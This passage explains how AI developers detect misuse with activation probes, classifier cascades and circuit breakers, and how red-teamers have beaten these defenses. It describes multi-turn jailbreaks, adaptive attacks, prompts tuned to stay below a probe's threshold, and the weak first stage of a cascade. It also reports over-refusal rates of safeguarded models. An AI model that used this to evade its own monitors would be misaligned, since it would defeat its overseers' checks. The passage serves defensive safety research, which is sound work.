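The label *y* and the penalty for wrong probabilities (BCE) are the same as for the output classifier. The weights *w*ₜ add up to 1, and the temperature *η* controls how unequal they are. When *η* is near zero, only the highest-scoring token counts, and when it is very high, all tokens count equally. The team set *η* to 1.

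For example, if an answer has four scored positions, three in the opening and one at the end, with smoothed logits of −4, −4, −4 and 3, the last position gets 99.7% of the weight.

| True label of the answer | Penalty if all positions count equally | Penalty with the softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.03 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 0.78 | 3.04 |

If the answer is harmful, these scores are what a developer wants, because they start low and then rise enough to raise an alarm. Equal weighting penalizes them heavily for the low early scores, while the softmax weighting hardly penalizes them. If the answer is harmless, the last score is a false alarm that would have stopped it. Equal weighting dilutes that mistake among three correct scores, while the softmax weighting counts it almost in full.

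A probe that gives every token of a harmful answer a low score is still penalized. If the logits are −4 at all four positions, the weights are equal and the penalty is 4.02, so training pushes the score up at one or more positions.

The smoothing and the weighting each improved robustness on their own, and using both worked best. The combination also beat the blend of current and highest scores that Sharma and colleagues used for their output classifier.

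### How the probe did on recorded attacks

The researchers trained a probe on Claude Sonnet 4's activations using about a quarter of the data they had used for their text classifiers, and more data didn't help. They labeled each exchange with the probability that a large constitutional classifier assigned to it, though the original labels from the synthetic data worked about as well.

They then tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which human red-teamers had tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these red-teamers had contributed to the classifiers' training data. For comparison, they ran two text classifiers on the same exchanges, one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and one about a third its size. They set all three thresholds to give the usual 0.1% refusal rate on public chatbot conversations.

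About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe, which was better than the smaller text classifier and almost as good as the Haiku-based one. Probes that used fewer layers consistently let more attacks through, so useful information about harm seems to be spread across the model.

At the same threshold, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. This may be because the activations indicate a text's subject more clearly than whether it is dangerous, so a weighted sum of them doesn't easily separate text about a weapon from text about related, ordinary chemistry. The probe would then be good at detecting suspicious subjects but poor at making the final decision about whether a request is harmful.

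The 1.4% probably underestimates how often real attacks would succeed. The researchers counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged the exchange at any point, even after some harmful detail had appeared. The red-teamers had also presumably targeted text classifiers, whereas someone attacking the probe could look for requests that keep its score low.

### How much computation a probe saves

A linear probe performs one multiplication and one addition for each activation. Cunningham and colleagues work through an example with Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, which they take to have 46 layers of 4,096 activations. A probe on all the layers needs

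2 × 46 × 4,096 = 376,832 operations per token,

or about 377,000. A separate text classifier has to run a whole language model of its own. For a small one with 4 billion weights, again at two operations per weight, that is about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

The probe needs so little computation because it reuses activations the guarded model has already computed. But operation counts leave out the time spent moving activations and waiting for scores. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) at the AI developer Reflection AI measured this overhead in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* by running a somewhat more complex probe on their model Beam, with 64 simultaneous users. The software held back each token until its score arrived. When the probe shared the model's four graphics processors, the model generated 4.8% fewer tokens per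 second, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth processor cut the slowdown to 0.6%, but the developer has to pay for that processor.

### Other ways to reuse the model's work

Anthropic's researchers had compared several ways of sharing computation before they built this probe. In the 2025 paper *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used roughly 70,000 synthetic examples to train detectors for prompts about biological weapons. They tested the detectors on disguised versions of dangerous questions and on prompts that had succeeded in earlier red-teaming.

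Their simplest probe averaged the activations over the whole prompt. It did worse than the smallest text classifier they tried, because a short dangerous request in a long prompt hardly changes the average. Scoring each token and taking the peak of a moving average of the scores worked much better. This version performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the guarded model.

A third version appended a question asking whether the prompt contained harmful biological information, and probed the activations at the end of the question, where the model should have gathered the information it needs to answer. This version did about as well as the moving average but took more computation, because the model has to process the extra text. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) recommends this kind of prompted probing to developers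 who have enough compute, because it needs less training data and generalizes well.

The strongest of the low-compute methods was a retrained copy of the model's last layer. The earlier layers run once and feed both the original last layer, which continues the conversation, and the copy, which outputs "harmful" or "not". This performed about as well as a separate classifier that uses 25% as much compute as the model, while using only about 4% in an illustrative estimate. The true figure depends on details of the model that Anthropic keeps confidential.

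All of these detectors judged only the prompt, and nobody had attacked them directly. The researchers warned that probes might do relatively worse against an attacker who targets them, partly because a probe depends on the model the attacker is manipulating.

### Cascades

A cascade runs a cheap detector on all traffic and passes only the suspicious cases to a costlier one. If the first stage costs *C*₁ per exchange, the second costs *C*₂, and a fraction *f* of the traffic goes on to the second stage, the average cost per exchange is

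*C* = *C*₁ + *f* · *C*₂

The first detector, which uses little compute, no longer has to be precise. A false positive triggers a second check, and the user still gets an answer if that check finds nothing wrong. The developer can therefore set the first detector's threshold very low, which reduces misses.

Before using probes, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade from the two text classifiers described above. The smaller one uses about a third as much compute as the larger, and it passed about 10% of the traffic on to the larger one. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute, the cascade uses an average of 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433 units. The first stage accounts for about 77% of that total. Reducing the second stage's compute would therefore save little, so the obvious target is the first classifier, which runs on all traffic.

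This system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. The newer large classifier and a more efficient pipeline accounted for a threefold reduction, and the cascade itself accounted for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

OpenAI uses a different first stage for biology. According to a passage from the GPT-5 system card that Cunningham and colleagues quote, a fast classifier first determines "whether or not the content is related to biology", and classification that needs more compute follows only when necessary. Recognizing a subject is easier than recognizing a jailbreak and doesn't require guessing the user's intentions, but harmless biology questions, such as students' homework, also get the second check. Anthropic's first stage screens for attempted misuse directly, which is harder but can let more ordinary science through.

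Either way, an attacker only has to get past the weaker first stage, because an exchange that it clears never reaches the better classifier. In the 2025 tests, putting a moving-average probe in front of a large classifier cut computation by more than a factor of ten with little loss of accuracy. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues cautioned that this result might not hold if attackers can find prompts that reliably score below the first threshold.

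### Why the probe and the text classifier make different mistakes

Two detectors are worth combining if they fail on different exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues checked this by ranking jailbreak attempts by each detector's score and comparing the rankings. The two text classifiers' rankings were more similar to each other than the probe's ranking was to the Haiku-based classifier's, even though all were trained on the same kind of data.

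A likely reason is that the probe and the text classifier work from different information. The text classifier has to interpret the words with its own, usually smaller, model. If a request is written in an obscure code that the classifier can't decode, the text looks harmless. The guarded model must decode the request to answer it, and its activations may contain some trace of the meaning. The probe can detect that trace, but it only computes a weighted sum of activations. The text classifier is a full language model trained on the constitution, and it can use many more steps of computation to distinguish a dangerous procedure from a textbook one.

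Cunningham and colleagues combine the probe with a text classifier by averaging their logits. In offline tests, the probe and the Haiku-based classifier together let through far fewer attacks than either did alone. Combining the two text classifiers helped only modestly and required more compute. The researchers chose the best weights on the same attacks they used for the test, which slightly inflates the result. Equal weights did almost as well, so the choice of weights can't explain much of the improvement.

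### The production system

The system that Anthropic built from these parts guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe scores every exchange while the model writes. When the score passes a first threshold, an exchange classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the exchange too. The system then combines the two logits:

*z* = 0.55 · *z*(probe) + 0.45 · *z*(classifier)

Suppose the system blocks an exchange when *z* is above zero. A disguised request that gets 4 from the probe and −1 from the classifier has a combined score of 2.2 − 0.45 = 1.75, so the system blocks it even though the classifier alone would have allowed it. A chemistry student's question might get 1 from the probe and −5 from the classifier. Its combined score is 0.55 − 2.25 = −1.7, so the system allows it.

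Anthropic tried the system in a shadow deployment, a trial alongside the normal service, on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or about 500 exchanges per million. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been real attacks, so the false positive rate can't be higher than 0.05%.

Most of the saving follows from the formula for cascades. With a probe as the first stage, *C*₁ is practically zero, and the average cost is about 5.5% of the Haiku-based classifier's. The older cascade cost 43.3% as much as that classifier, nearly eight times as much as the new system. The single exchange classifier cost 5.4 times as much as the older cascade, and so about 40 times as much as the new system. As before, the table is based on the assumption that the original pair of classifiers adds 24 cents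 to every dollar spent on running the chatbot.

| System | Compute, with the original pair at 100 | Added cost per dollar | Real traffic refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 24 cents | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 36 cents | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 6.7 cents | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.8 cents | 0.050% |

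The last system flagged slightly more traffic than the two before it. The systems guarded different models at different times, so these small differences may come from the traffic itself. The difference in compute is much too large to explain that way.

### Very long prompts

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini. These probes read only the prompt, but a Gemini prompt can be a million tokens long.

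A probe that averages its logits over all tokens works badly on very long prompts, because a short attack barely changes the average. If a prompt has 900,000 tokens with logits of −3, and an attack raises 100 of them to 5, the average moves from −3 to −2.999. In the team's tests, a linear averaging probe missed 99.1% of the attacks hidden in long prompts. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, still missed 87.9%.

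Taking the highest score in the prompt solves that problem but causes false alarms, because any one of a million tokens can trigger one. One probe that used only peak scores missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82.1% of long harmless prompts. The researchers selected a design that takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3.0% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts, although it was trained only on short prompts. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, but at 22 times the training cost.

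Kramár and colleagues also used a cascade, with one more threshold than Anthropic's. It blocks prompts with very high probe scores, clears those with very low ones, and sends the rest to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error are wide, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

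The selected probe still missed 42.5% of harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a narrative. Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the same prompts as text, missed 20.7%. The model may represent harm in a similar way with and without a story, but a probe trained on other kinds of prompts doesn't necessarily detect it. The researchers say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defense.

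### Finding the harmful part of a long session

A coding agent may work for hours on harmless tasks and do one harmful thing in the middle. A probe's score should rise for that part and fall again afterward. A single label for the whole session gives the probe little help in learning this because it doesn't identify the harmful part, which is the same problem that arose with harmless openings. Alfano and colleagues used a language model to divide each session into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and to label each chunk. They trained their probe on about a million chunks.

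The probe reads only one of Beam's layers, but it is more complex than a weighted sum. A small neural network compresses the activations at each token. A second component then updates a running summary of the session, so the score can take earlier messages into account. The probe has about 350,000 weights, compared with 501 billion in Beam.

This type of probe was much better at locating harm when trained on chunk labels than on one label per session. For harmful requests, it scored about 0.90 with chunk labels and about 0.64 with session labels, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection. Session labels were slightly better for deciding whether a session contained any harm.

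The researchers mainly compared the probe with Kimi K3, a large open language model that read each chunk as text. They set both detectors to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a calibration set. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks and Kimi K3 caught 72.7%, but the probe also flagged more harmless chunks (10.8% compared with 7.2%). The two were nearly equal on whole sessions, with the probe catching 94.1% of harmful sessions and Kimi K3 catching 92.6%. The probe had also been trained on labels from the same process that produced the test labels, whereas Kimi K3 was given only a written policy.

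On isolated cybersecurity requests outside the main test set, Kimi K3 and two other language models did better than the probe when false positives had to be rare. The probe raised false alarms in 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, compared with 0.03% for Kimi K3, which judged each session as a whole. So a specialized probe can match a far larger text monitor on the long sessions it was built for, but it compares less well elsewhere.

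Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had got past Beam's existing safeguards. They treated an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the response, which lowered the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacking agent had received no feedback from the probe, so it could not adapt to it.

Other developers have adopted the technique. Alfano and colleagues compare probe designs, including one that OpenAI described in November 2026, and cite cyber monitors that the interpretability company Goodfire built for Kimi K3 in October. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a cascade that monitors the company's own AI agents for unauthorized behavior, with activation probes as the first layer and a model-based reviewer as the next.

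### A new model needs a new probe

A probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, whereas a text classifier can guard any chatbot because all chatbots produce text. Another model may have a different number of activations, and even if the number is the same, the direction that indicates harm in one model may not indicate it in the other. An outside company that can use a model only through its text interface can't run a probe on it.

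Smaller changes to a model may also make a probe unreliable. Developers regularly fine-tune their models or quantize them (store the weights with less precision to save memory). *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that earlier research had not systematically tested whether probes stay reliable after such routine updates. An unreliable probe would still output scores, so the developer might not notice that it was missing attacks. Training a new linear probe is quick once the labeled exchanges exist, but the developer also has to set the thresholds again and repeat the red-teaming, which takes people far longer.

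## What do circuit breakers do inside the model, and how well have they held up?

Circuit breakers, unlike classifiers and probes, change the model itself. They disrupt its activations when it begins a harmful answer, usually so badly that the rest comes out as nonsense. They need no second model and add no computation after training. Zou and colleagues introduced the method in June 2024 and reported that it stopped most of the attacks they tried, which covered a wide range, on two small open models. In later tests it has done fairly well against fixed, single-message attacks, but badly against people who could adapt to the model's replies over a conversation.

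### Why disrupt the answer instead of blocking the request?

A model with refusal training goes into a refusing state when it recognizes a harmful request. If a jailbreak gets around that state, the model can still produce the activations it needs to write the harmful answer. Developers often respond with adversarial training, which means collecting known attacks and training the model to refuse those too. This tends to work on the attacks in the training data but much less well on others.

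Zou and colleagues focus on the output. No matter how a customer asks for the lemon-cake recipe, the bakery's chatbot has to write it down to reveal it. If the activations behind that answer are much the same each time, a developer can disrupt them without knowing which attack the user will try. The model also takes many steps to write an answer, and the attacker has to keep it on track through all of them, so the attack can fail at many points.

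The argument depends on that "if", which the 2024 paper takes for granted and later experiments put to the test.

### Two sets of training examples

The training method, representation rerouting, uses two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful text whose activations the training should disrupt. The retain set contains text that the model should process exactly as before.

To build the first set, the researchers had an uncensored language model write short harmful requests and answers in many categories. They discarded examples whose wording was too close to the test requests.

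Models that already refuse well, such as Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, complicate this training. If a training example opens with a harmful request, the model's activations may mostly reflect the refusal it is about to give, and the training would then disrupt the refusal. The researchers therefore included harmful answers with the requests removed. Because the model has no request to refuse, its activations are closer to those of a jailbroken model. Adding these examples lowered the average success rate of six attacks on Llama-3 from 5.8% to 2.5%.

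The retain set contains ordinary conversations and prompts that test for exaggerated refusals. For Llama-3 it also includes normal refusals of harmful requests, so that the model keeps declining politely when it can. Without these refusals, the attacks succeeded even less often, 0.6% of the time, but the model's general ability fell.

### Small adapters on a frozen model

The researchers froze the original weights and trained adapters, small sets of extra weights whose output is added to that of the original ones. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million entries. An adapter for it could be the product of a 4,096 by 16 matrix and a 16 by 4,096 matrix, which together have 131,072 entries, less than 1% as many.

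Freezing the original weights also keeps the original model available as a reference. Each training text runs through the model twice, with and without the adapters, and the training compares the two sets of activations. Zou and colleagues put adapters in layers 0 to 20 and compared activations at layers 10 and 20. Training took 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one GPU.

### The two losses, worked in two dimensions

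Let *h* be the original activations for some text and *h*′ the activations with the adapters switched on. For harmful text, the training minimizes the rerouting loss:

*L*(reroute) = max(0, cos(*h*, *h*′)), where cos(*h*, *h*′) = *h* · *h*′ / (|*h*| |*h*′|)

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. For harmless text, the training minimizes the retain loss, which is the distance between the two vectors:

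*L*(retain) = |*h* − *h*′|

Suppose a model has only two activations and the original vector is (3, 4), which has length 5. If the adapters change it to (4, 3), the cosine is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, so the direction has hardly changed. If they change it to (−4, 3), the cosine is (3 × −4 + 4 × 3) / 25 = 0.

| Modified vector | Cosine with (3, 4) | Rerouting loss, if the text is harmful | Retain loss, if the text is harmless |
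|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (6, 8) | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.41 |
| (−4, 3) | 0 | 0 | 7.07 |
| (−3, −4) | −1 | 0 | 10 |

Making the vector longer, as in (6, 8), doesn't lower the rerouting loss, because the loss depends only on direction. Turning it past a right angle doesn't help either, since the loss can't go below zero. Only two directions are at right angles to (3, 4) in two dimensions, but a space of 4,096 dimensions has infinitely many such directions, and the loss is zero for all of them. This is probably why a model with circuit breakers tends to produce gibberish where a refusal would be more useful.

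The total loss is a weighted sum whose weights change during training. At step *t* of *T*,

*L* = *α*(1 − *t*/2*T*) · *L*(reroute) + *α*(*t*/2*T*) · *L*(retain)

For Llama-3 the researchers set *α* to 10, so the weights start at 10 for rerouting and 0 for retaining, reach 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through training, and end at 5 each. Training therefore concentrates first on disrupting harmful activations, then increasingly on keeping harmless ones in place. For example, a harmful text's vector might have moved only from (3, 4) to (4, 3) by the halfway point, and a harmless text's vector might have drifted by the same amount. The total loss would then be 7.5 × 0.96 + 2.5 × 1.41 = 10.7. It would fall to zero if the harmful vector reached (−4, 3) and the harmless one returned to its starting point.

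The team also tried pushing harmful activations toward random directions. Some versions failed to train on Llama-3, and the one that did let through 9.7% of attacks, compared with 2.5% for the cosine loss.

Zou and colleagues gave Llama-3 the opening words of a harmful answer and compared its activations with and without circuit breakers. The activations diverged sharply from layer 10 onward while the model was still reading those words. In another case, where the key word was slightly disguised, a Mistral model's activations diverged only after it began writing. The researchers say this later disruption is common under attack, and that the text becomes meaningless before it reveals harmful knowledge.

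### What the original tests found

The main test used HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks. The researchers tried direct requests and nine kinds of attack, including jailbreaks written by people, strings found by computer search, translations, and attacks with access to the model's internals. They did not train on any of these attacks, but they chose the training settings using attack cases from HarmBench's validation set. The first four rows below give attack success rates in percent.

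| | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B, adversarially trained | Mistral-7B, circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers | Cygnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 77.4 | 14.2 | 6.8 | 8.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Strings found by search | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Average of all ten conditions | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
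| Conversation quality (MT-Bench) | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 | 8.21 |
| Knowledge and reasoning, average | 65.4 | 61.2 | 65.4 | 68.8 | 68.3 | 71.9 |

The Mistral model adversarially trained against attack strings found by search resists such strings better than the version with circuit breakers does. Across all ten conditions, however, attacks on the adversarially trained model succeed about three times as often, and its conversation score is much lower. This is good evidence that targeting the model's answer generalizes better than targeting one attack, at least for the kinds of attacks in this test.

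Cygnet is a version of Llama-3-8B from Gray Swan AI, the company where Zou and several co-authors worked. It combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling activations, so its results don't show what circuit breakers achieve alone.

The capability scores hardly changed, but the models became somewhat more likely to refuse harmless requests. On 500 non-toxic requests from real conversations, Llama-3's refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2% and Mistral's from 2.0% to 3.4%. The adversarially trained Mistral refused 10.6%.

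Zou and colleagues also tested circuit breakers on a model that reads images. They paired 133 harmful prompts with images, then altered the images by computer to make the model comply. The model complied with 91.0% of the prompts without circuit breakers and 14.3% with them. Instructing the model to refuse harmful questions instead didn't help, and it complied with 96.2%. In a test of AI agents, the team made 100 requests for harmful actions, such as sending a fraudulent email, and forced the model to begin its reply with the name of the tool it would need. Circuit breakers reduced compliance from 82% to 14%, and the model's score for ordinary tool use rose slightly, from 74.8 to 76.0.

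The researchers trained a separate version on each of six categories of harm, and each version resisted attacks best in its own category. Training on broad categories, such as illegal activities, generalized better than training on narrow ones, such as cybercrime. A developer using circuit breakers may not need a list of attacks, but does need examples that cover the harmful content well. Constitutional classifiers have the same requirement.

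### Does the model need rerouting at all?

A developer could use the same data to train a probe and stop the answer when the probe detects harm. Zou and colleagues tried this with a linear probe and a small neural network. Each probe scored every token of the answer, and the system replaced the answer with a refusal if any score passed a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that each probe rejected about as many harmless requests as the rerouted model did.

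| Average attack success over five conditions | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| With a linear probe | 19.0% | 9.0% |
| With a small neural network as the probe | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| With circuit breakers | 11.2% | 3.1% |

Rerouting did best, but the linear probe achieved 89% of rerouting's reduction on Mistral and 80% on Llama-3. Checking the activations throughout the answer, without changing the model, therefore seems to provide much of the benefit. These probes lacked the smoothing over neighboring tokens that Anthropic's researchers later found helpful, so a better probe might close more of the gap. However, a determined attacker might target the probes, which none of the attacks in this comparison did.

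A probe can also detect that a circuit breaker has been triggered, which would let the system stop the gibberish and tell the user why.

### Attackers with more access or more attempts

Within weeks, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) reported a 100% attack success rate against both released models, in a setting where the original test had found 15.7% for Mistral and 9.6% for Llama-3. The attack needs direct access to the model's internal computation, which users of a hosted chatbot don't have. It also succeeded every time against three open models without circuit breakers. Schwinn and Geisler consider the attack relevant mostly to open models and useful for checking claims of unusually high robustness.

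The choice of grader matters more for circuit breakers than for most safeguards, because a disrupted model may write a few compliant words and then nonsense. In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) attacked the released circuit-breaker version of Llama-3. They made six attempts at each of 41 requests and kept the most harmful result. The attack succeeded on 90% of requests according to HarmBench's grader, but on 29% according to a second grader that scores how harmful an answer is. For the original Llama-3, the rates were 100% and 90%.

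Simko and colleagues suspect that HarmBench's grader relies too much on how an answer begins. If the second grader is right, circuit breakers still prevented about two-thirds of the useful answers, even against an attacker with access to the model's internals. But grading errors probably don't explain all of the earlier result, because Schwinn and Geisler checked a sample of their answers by hand and found the grader mostly correct.

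The original findings have partly held up against text-only attacks. When Simko and colleagues repeated the test with attack strings found by search, 31.3% of attacks succeeded on the original Llama-3 and 2.9% succeeded on the version with circuit breakers, according to HarmBench's grader. The second figure is close to the 2.5% that Zou and colleagues had reported. With a newer and stronger search method, the two rates rose to 52.5% and 13.8%.

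Circuit breakers did much worse in a stronger test. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that an attack that adapts to the defense reached a 100% success rate against them on HarmBench. The paper concludes more generally that a low success rate on a fixed set of attacks shouldn't count as evidence of robustness.

### What happens over a conversation

Zou and colleagues limited their claims to single-turn exchanges, in which the attacker sends one message and gets one answer. Real users can ask follow-up questions. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues at the data company Scale AI asked experienced red-teamers to get harmful answers to 240 HarmBench requests through an ordinary chat interface. Each tester had up to 30 minutes per request, and up to three testers could try the same one.

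Human testers succeeded on 51.7% of the requests against Llama-3 with circuit breakers, while six automated attacks together succeeded on 8.3%. The testers' successful attacks on this model took 13.9 minutes on average. Against Cygnet, the testers succeeded on 70.4% of the requests. In the original paper, the automated attacks scored zero against Cygnet, except for one that needed internal access, though the two tests may have given the model different instructions.

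Circuit breakers still did better than the other defenses in the study. The testers succeeded on 75.4% and 87.9% of requests against two other training methods applied to the same Llama-3 model. The comparison with automated attacks doesn't isolate the effect of sending several messages, because human testers can also improvise. However, over 90% of the successful HarmBench jailbreaks took more than one turn.

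Circuit breakers also gave little protection in an automated test at Microsoft that used a language model in place of human attackers. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) had the model conduct conversations that escalated gradually toward ten harmful goals, with 20 attempts at each. The attacks succeeded 64.2% of the time on the original Llama-3 and 54.2% of the time with circuit breakers. With at most 200 attempts per model, chance alone could nearly account for that difference. The effect also varied widely between goals. Success fell from 55.6% to 7.1% for one goal but barely changed for several others.

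### Is the harmful state the same for every attack?

Bullwinkel and colleagues then examined the model's activations to find out why the protection failed. They took the harmful final answers from five successful conversations and reran each one through the model with different numbers of earlier turns before it. The answer's wording stayed the same, so only the context could change its activations.

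To interpret the activations, the researchers trained a small neural network to distinguish the original circuit breaker set from the retain set. It labeled more than 99% of tokens correctly in single-turn examples it hadn't seen. But it tended to label fewer of the answer's tokens harmful as they included more of the conversation. By the end of the conversation, the activations for the harmful answers lay closer to those for harmless text. When they replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same thing, the share of tokens labeled harmful rose again.

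The same instructions can produce "harmful" activations after a direct request and "harmless" ones after a gradual approach, which contradicts the strongest form of the claim behind circuit breakers. Rerouting trained on the first kind may therefore not affect the second kind. Putting all the earlier turns into a single message gave nearly identical results, so the cause seems to be the content of the earlier turns rather than the format of the conversation.

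The evidence for a general rule is limited to five conversations, one style of attack and one base model. The classifier was also trained only on single-turn examples, so it might have responded to some difference other than harm.

*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) suggests that the model still represents the harm, but differently. The study compared harmful and harmless conversations in three small open models, using three automated attack methods. For each method, it measured activations at the end of the user's last message and subtracted the average for harmless conversations from the average for harmful ones. The resulting directions had low to moderate cosine similarity with each other, so there was no single direction for harm. A direction from one method still distinguished harmful from harmless conversations moderately well for the other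 methods, and harmful conversations became easier to distinguish as they went on.

The two findings are compatible. Bullwinkel and colleagues applied a single-turn classifier to the answer, while Husieva and Alvarez derived new directions from multi-turn conversations and measured activations at the user's message. A gradual conversation could shift the signs of harm to directions that single-turn training never covered. But Husieva and Alvarez didn't test a model with circuit breakers, and their result is a correlation. Harm may become easier to detect only because the later messages are more explicit.

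Changes of format have a similar but milder effect. Simko and colleagues translated harmful requests and answers into five languages, varied the capitalization, and measured how far circuit breakers moved the activations for each version. For the least affected version of each request, the shift was on average 63% as large as for the plain English original, so the disruption carries over to other forms of text but is weaker.

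### Training on conversations, and what it costs

If harm remains detectable in conversations, a developer should be able to extend the protection by adding conversations to the circuit breaker set. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this on three small open models in *X-Boundary*. It worked, but the models rejected many more harmless prompts. The researchers then developed a modified method, also called X-Boundary, to reduce these rejections. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B in percent.

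| | Original model | Circuit breakers trained on conversations | X-Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of ActorAttack | 58.5 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| Success of RedQueen | 25.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Success of Crescendo | 34.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Harmless prompts refused, XSTest | 6.8 | 23.6 | 8.4 |
| Harmless prompts refused, OKTest | 9.0 | 27.7 | 14.0 |
| Harmless prompts refused, OR-Bench | 8.0 | 36.0 | 8.0 |
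| Harmless prompts refused, PHTest | 13.7 | 52.0 | 28.7 |

The first three rows are automated multi-turn attacks. The training conversations came from the same research as ActorAttack, so the improvement on the other two attacks is better evidence that the training generalizes. None of these figures measures how the retrained models would do against human testers like Scale AI's.

Lu, Liu and colleagues attribute the extra refusals to harmful text and similar-looking harmless text having similar activations. For example, a question about what methamphetamine does to the body produces activations close to those of harmful requests about the drug, so rerouting disrupts both. X-Boundary adds such borderline examples to the retain set and uses a third loss to push the activations for refusals to a right angle with those for borderline harmless text. Harmful activations mostly end up near the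 refusal activations during training, so this loss separates them from the harmless ones too.

Estimates of how often circuit breakers reject harmless prompts vary widely. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) compares five defenses on Llama-3-8B and finds that circuit breakers reject the fewest, 16.5%, while the others reject between 20.0% and 39.5%. The original paper's figure was 6.2%, and the retrained version in the table reached 52.0% on one test. Part of the difference comes from the prompts, since the 6.2% figure is for requests from real conversations, whereas the tests in the table use prompts designed to provoke mistaken refusals. The training data also differed. A rate from one of these tests is therefore a weak predictor of how often another service's users would have harmless prompts rejected.

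A mistaken circuit break can also disrupt a conversation more than a mistaken refusal. Scale AI's testers reported that once the model had produced gibberish, they usually had to start again or go back to an earlier point. One tester said that even a question about what doctors do could end in gibberish once the answer mentioned disease, though that comment may partly concern another model in the study, which was trained to forget hazardous biology.

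### Attempts to improve the loss

The rerouting loss moves harmful activations away from their original direction but doesn't specify where they should go. Two successors from 2025 add a destination.

*Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues, 2025) replaces the cosine with plain distance. In its method, RepBend, one term of the training loss rewards the model for moving harmful activations as far as possible from where they started. Another draws the activations for harmful prompts toward each other, which is meant to produce consistent refusals instead of random text. Two more keep the activations and output probabilities for harmless text close to the original model's. The researchers report reductions in attack success of up to 95%.

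Unlike the cosine-based loss, a loss based on distance can always be reduced further. Once the vector (3, 4) has become (−4, 3), the rerouting loss is zero and can't fall any lower. RepBend's loss is lower still at (−8, 6), which is farther away, and keeps falling with distance, so the developer has to stop the training at the right moment. In tests by Simko and colleagues, the released RepBend version of Llama-3 solved only 49% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 75% for both the original model and the one with circuit breakers.

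Simko and colleagues propose a loss based on relative distances:

*L* = max(0, *d*(*a*, *p*) − *d*(*a*, *n*) + *m*)

For harmful text, the loss is the distance from the new activation vector *a* to *p*, the average of the new vectors for harmful text, minus the distance from *a* to its original vector *n*, plus a margin *m*. If those distances are 2 and 5 and the margin is 4, the loss is 2 − 5 + 4 = 1. Moving *a* one unit farther from *n*, without changing its distance from *p*, brings the loss to zero, after which this loss no longer moves *a*. A matching loss keeps harmless activations near their original positions and away from the harmful average.

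In its developers' tests, this method blocked all the strings found by search and kept mathematics scores within about a point of the original model's. The developers also trained a version on artificially disturbed activations, to imitate the effect of a strong attack inside the model. The attack with internal access succeeded against that version on 4.9% of requests according to the stricter grader, compared with 29% for circuit breakers. HarmBench's grader still gave a rate of 76%, so the two graders' results continued to differ widely. The new method also did better than circuit breakers on Mistral-7B, but that model remained easier to attack than Llama-3.

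### Hidden abilities and actual use

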